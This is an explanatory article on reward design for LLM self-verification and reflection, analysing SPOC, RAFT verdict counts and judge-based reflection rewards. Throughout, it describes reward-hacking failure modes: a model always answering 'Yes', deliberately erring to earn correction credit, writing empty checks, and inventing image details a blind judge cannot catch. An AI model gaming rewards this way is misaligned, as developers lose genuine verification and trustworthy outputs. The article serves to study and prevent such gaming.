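Many checks end in a verdict, and where the developer knows the answer, a program can tell whether the verdict is right. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, train models this way with a method called SPOC. The model writes a solution, then a short verification that ends in "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the solution is correct. After a "No" it tries again. The rewards are:

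- solution: 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0;
- verification: 1 if its verdict matches the truth about the solution, otherwise 0.

A correct "Yes" gets the same reward as a correct "No", so this scheme doesn't penalize the model for confirming a correct answer. The reward also takes little compute, since it requires only the known answer and no additional model.

Adding these rewards up over a response would encourage a model to get its first solution wrong on purpose. A response with a wrong solution, a correct "No", a right solution and a correct "Yes" would earn 3, while one with only a right solution and a correct "Yes" would earn 2. One version of SPOC avoids this by computing a separate advantage for each message, so a wrong first solution gets no credit for later rewards.

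The bigger weakness is that a constant verdict can score well. If 90% of the solutions are right, a model that always writes "Yes" earns 0.90 per verdict without checking anything. Compare it with a real checker that accepts 95% of right solutions and rejects 60% of wrong ones:

| Solutions that are right | Always "Yes" | Real checker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
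| 95% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Checking earns less reward than always agreeing once solution accuracy exceeds about 92%. As with marker inflation, the problem gets worse as the model gets better at the task.

### Balancing the yeses and noes

A developer can remove this advantage by giving right and wrong solutions equal total weight. If 90% of solutions are right, a correct verdict on a right solution earns 1 / (2 × 0.9), or 0.56, and a correct verdict on a wrong one earns 1 / (2 × 0.1), or 5. Always answering "Yes" or always answering "No" then averages 0.50, whatever share of the solutions is right, while the real checker averages 0.78.

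Zhao and colleagues instead balance the data before reinforcement learning. They fine-tune the model on verified solutions and weight the examples so that right and wrong solutions count about equally. They found that this made verdicts more accurate and later training more stable. But the balance covers only the fine-tuning examples. During reinforcement learning, the model judges its own solutions, and the share of right ones rises.

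The version with a separate advantage for each message partly corrects for this because it compares verdicts on the same question. Suppose seven of eight solutions are right and the model accepts all eight. The seven correct verdicts get an advantage of +0.38 each and the mistaken one gets −2.65, so accepting by default brings no benefit on average. But if all eight are wrong and the model accepts them all, every verdict gets an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing about the solutions it most needs to reject.

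Zhao and colleagues publish verdict counts for three Llama models, which they trained with a different algorithm called RAFT. For each question, RAFT picks one of the model's responses to learn from, preferring one whose final solution is right. These are the verdicts on first solutions to the 500 problems of MATH-500:

| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct verdicts | Score for always "Yes" |
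|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 266 of 295 | 135 of 205 | 80.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 385 of 385 | 15 of 115 | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 385 of 389 | 24 of 111 | 81.8% | 77.8% |

The small model is better at checking than the two large ones, although all three give a similar share of correct verdicts. It rejects two-thirds of its wrong solutions, while Llama-3.1-70B accepts 100 of 115 and is only three points better than a model that always agrees. Averaging the acceptance rate for right solutions with the rejection rate for wrong ones gives 78% for the small model, and 57% and 60% for the large ones.

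The reward may not be the only cause. A stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, and RAFT favors correct final solutions, so the model has more correct "Yes" verdicts than correct "No" verdicts to learn from. The same effect can also favor "No" verdicts. On AIME 2024, the 8-billion-parameter model solved one of 30 problems on its first attempt and rejected all 30 solutions, so 29 of its verdicts were correct.

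SPOC still improved the models. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.2% to 61.0% for the small model and from 65.8% to 77.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. Most of the gain came from better first solutions. Second attempts added 0.4 points for the larger model and 2.0 points for the small one, where they corrected 18 wrong answers and made 8 correct answers wrong.

With the small model, Zhao and colleagues also tried other ways of rewarding verifications. One variant rewarded a verification whenever the solution was right, regardless of the verdict, which amounts to a marker reward gated on correctness. It scored 58.4% on MATH-500, compared with 59.8% for no verification reward and 61.0% for rewarding correct verdicts. This is the order one would hope for, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only 13 problems. On two smaller competition sets, the scores differed by at most three problems, in no consistent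 direction.

Even a balanced verdict reward depends only on the "Yes" or "No", so the text before it need not contain any actual checking. SPOC comes close to teaching the model to write such text. When Zhao and colleagues generated their fine-tuning examples, they told the model that its explanation for a right solution should be "I think the solution is correct." The model may work something out internally before it writes that sentence, but a reader can't tell whether it did.

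### When the verdict also ends the work

A mistaken "Yes" does more harm when it stops the model from trying again. In the image-generation experiment from *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, the bonus for stopping correctly led the model to mark 112 wrong images as done, and final accuracy was 79% instead of 82%.

By contrast, the model trained without the bonus made all three permitted edits to every image, although it could have stopped earlier. The edits fixed 61.1% of the images that were wrong at first and broke 9.3% of those that were right. In one published failure, from later in the same run, the first image correctly shows four giraffes. The model counts three and asks for another, then repeats the mistake in each later round, even though the image now contains five.

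These rates give a rough idea of when stopping is sensible. If an image has a probability p of being right, the three edits raise its chance of ending up right as long as

(1 − p) × 0.611 > p × 0.093

which holds until p reaches about 87%. With the bonus, stopping paid from 50%. A much smaller bonus might have worked. With a penalty of 0.5 for stopping on a wrong image and a bonus of B for stopping on a right one, stopping breaks even at p = 0.5 / (0.5 + B). Setting B to 0.075 would put that point at 87%, leaving aside the other terms in the reward. The study's version of GRPO would also keep such a small bonus small, because it never divides by a standard deviation below 0.1.

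### Five principles for a judge

A judge can give credit for a sound confirmation, and it can also read the text that a verdict reward ignores. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* has the most detailed instructions for one. Wang and colleagues rank their five principles so that the lower ones are conditions for the higher ones:

1. Truthfulness: the reflection judges the earlier step correctly.
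2. Constructiveness: it proposes a correction or a next step.
3. Specificity: it says exactly where the error is.
4. Substantiveness: it does some real verification, such as deriving a formula again.
5. Information gain: it opens up a new path or ends a loop, and doesn't just restate.

The judge then gives the whole response a single score:

| Score | What the reflection does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Calls a right step wrong, or confirms a wrong one |
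| 3–5 | Repeats the same faulty logic, stays vague, or finds an error without fixing it |
| 6–8 | Finds an error and fixes it |
| 9–10 | Verifies the answer by a different method, or finds a much simpler route |

Under these rules, "Wait, yes, it's 40" should get at most 2 when the answer is 41. "Wait, yes, it's 41" is true but adds nothing, so it would probably score between 3 and 5. This is far better than a keyword count, which would give both full credit. But making an error and fixing it scores 6 to 8, so a response that corrects its own mistake can outscore one that was right from the start and contains only a routine check. This gives the model some incentive to make errors deliberately and then fix them, unless it learns to verify right answers by a second method.

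The scores also depend on whether the judge can follow the mathematics, since it receives the question and the response but no reference solution. Wang and colleagues name GPT-4o as an example of a suitable judge. Zhao and colleagues list a score of 9.3% for GPT-4o on AIME 2024, while the 7-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained scored 60.2% before reinforcement learning. The training problems came from a different competition set, so the gap between the two models may have been smaller on those problems.

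With this reward, average accuracy on four test sets rose from 61.7% to 65.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 47.3% to 50.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. To see what the judge contributed, the team trained the smaller model with the judge's score alone, with the outcome reward alone and with both. On AIME 2024, the two single-reward runs levelled off at around 42–44%, and the combined run peaked near 49%. However, the test has only 30 problems, so a peak score overstates a run's accuracy. In the main results, the model trained with both rewards scores 44.2% on the same test, hardly above the single-reward runs.

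The share of the larger model's reflection keywords that appeared in right answers also rose on AIME 2024, from 26% in the original model to half. By the same calculation as before, the average wrong answer had about 1.7 times as many keywords as the average right one, down from about three and a half times. This change could have come from fewer pointless checks in failed attempts, or from extra "waits" in answers that were already right.

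Wang and colleagues also had the trained model criticise another model's solutions to AIME 2024, which raised the share of right answers from 23.3% to 50.0%. It fixed nine wrong answers and spoiled one right one, whereas the original model fixed one and spoiled two. The trained model was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it solves about 63% of these problems by itself, so it could have reached 50% by ignoring the other solution and writing its own.

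### A judge that can't see the picture

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect to Inform*, have a judge look for one thing only, which is new information. They train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images and to include a reflection in which it examines the image again. The reward is

0.4 × format + 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × reflection

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer. Reflection is 1 if the judge finds that the model went back to the image and drew something new and relevant from it. The format term is 0 for a well-formed response, −1 for faults such as a missing block, and −2 for an empty or meaningless reflection. The reflection reward doesn't require a correct answer, so a wrong answer with an approved reflection earns 0.4.

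The judge is Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model that is told it can't see the image. It can recognise a reflection that merely repeats earlier reasoning, but it can't tell whether the model being trained noticed a detail or made it up. "Looking again, there is a small red sign on the left" reads like new information whether or not there is a sign. The accuracy term discourages inventions that lead to wrong answers, but an invented detail that doesn't change a right answer isn't penalised and can earn 0.4.

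The main evidence against empty checks comes from Lv and colleagues, who sorted 100 responses from each of six test sets by what the reflection did. Reflections that added nothing were fairly common after fine-tuning and had almost vanished by the end of training. But the categories rest on the same idea of information gain as the reward, so the count could fall in the same way if the model had learned to invent details. Attention maps are more reassuring. In the published examples, the original model's attention to the image fades as its answer gets longer, while the trained model's attention rises again during the reflection.

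Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy, from 80.1% to 83.8% on V*-Bench, which tests whether models can find small details, and from 49.6% to 52.5% on MathVerse. These gains come from the whole training stage, so they don't show how much the reflection reward contributed.

Neither team's main experiments tested how often the judge rewards empty checks. Such a test would take little effort. For mathematics, a developer could replace real checks with restatements of the answer and have the judge score both versions. For images, the developer could insert details that aren't in the picture, or use a reflection written about a different image.

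Letting the judge see the image would help with invented details, but even a strong judge can still accept too much. In a comparison in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-5.5 inspected the original model's images and either asked for an edit or approved them. It approved 67 of the 163 wrong images without asking for any changes.
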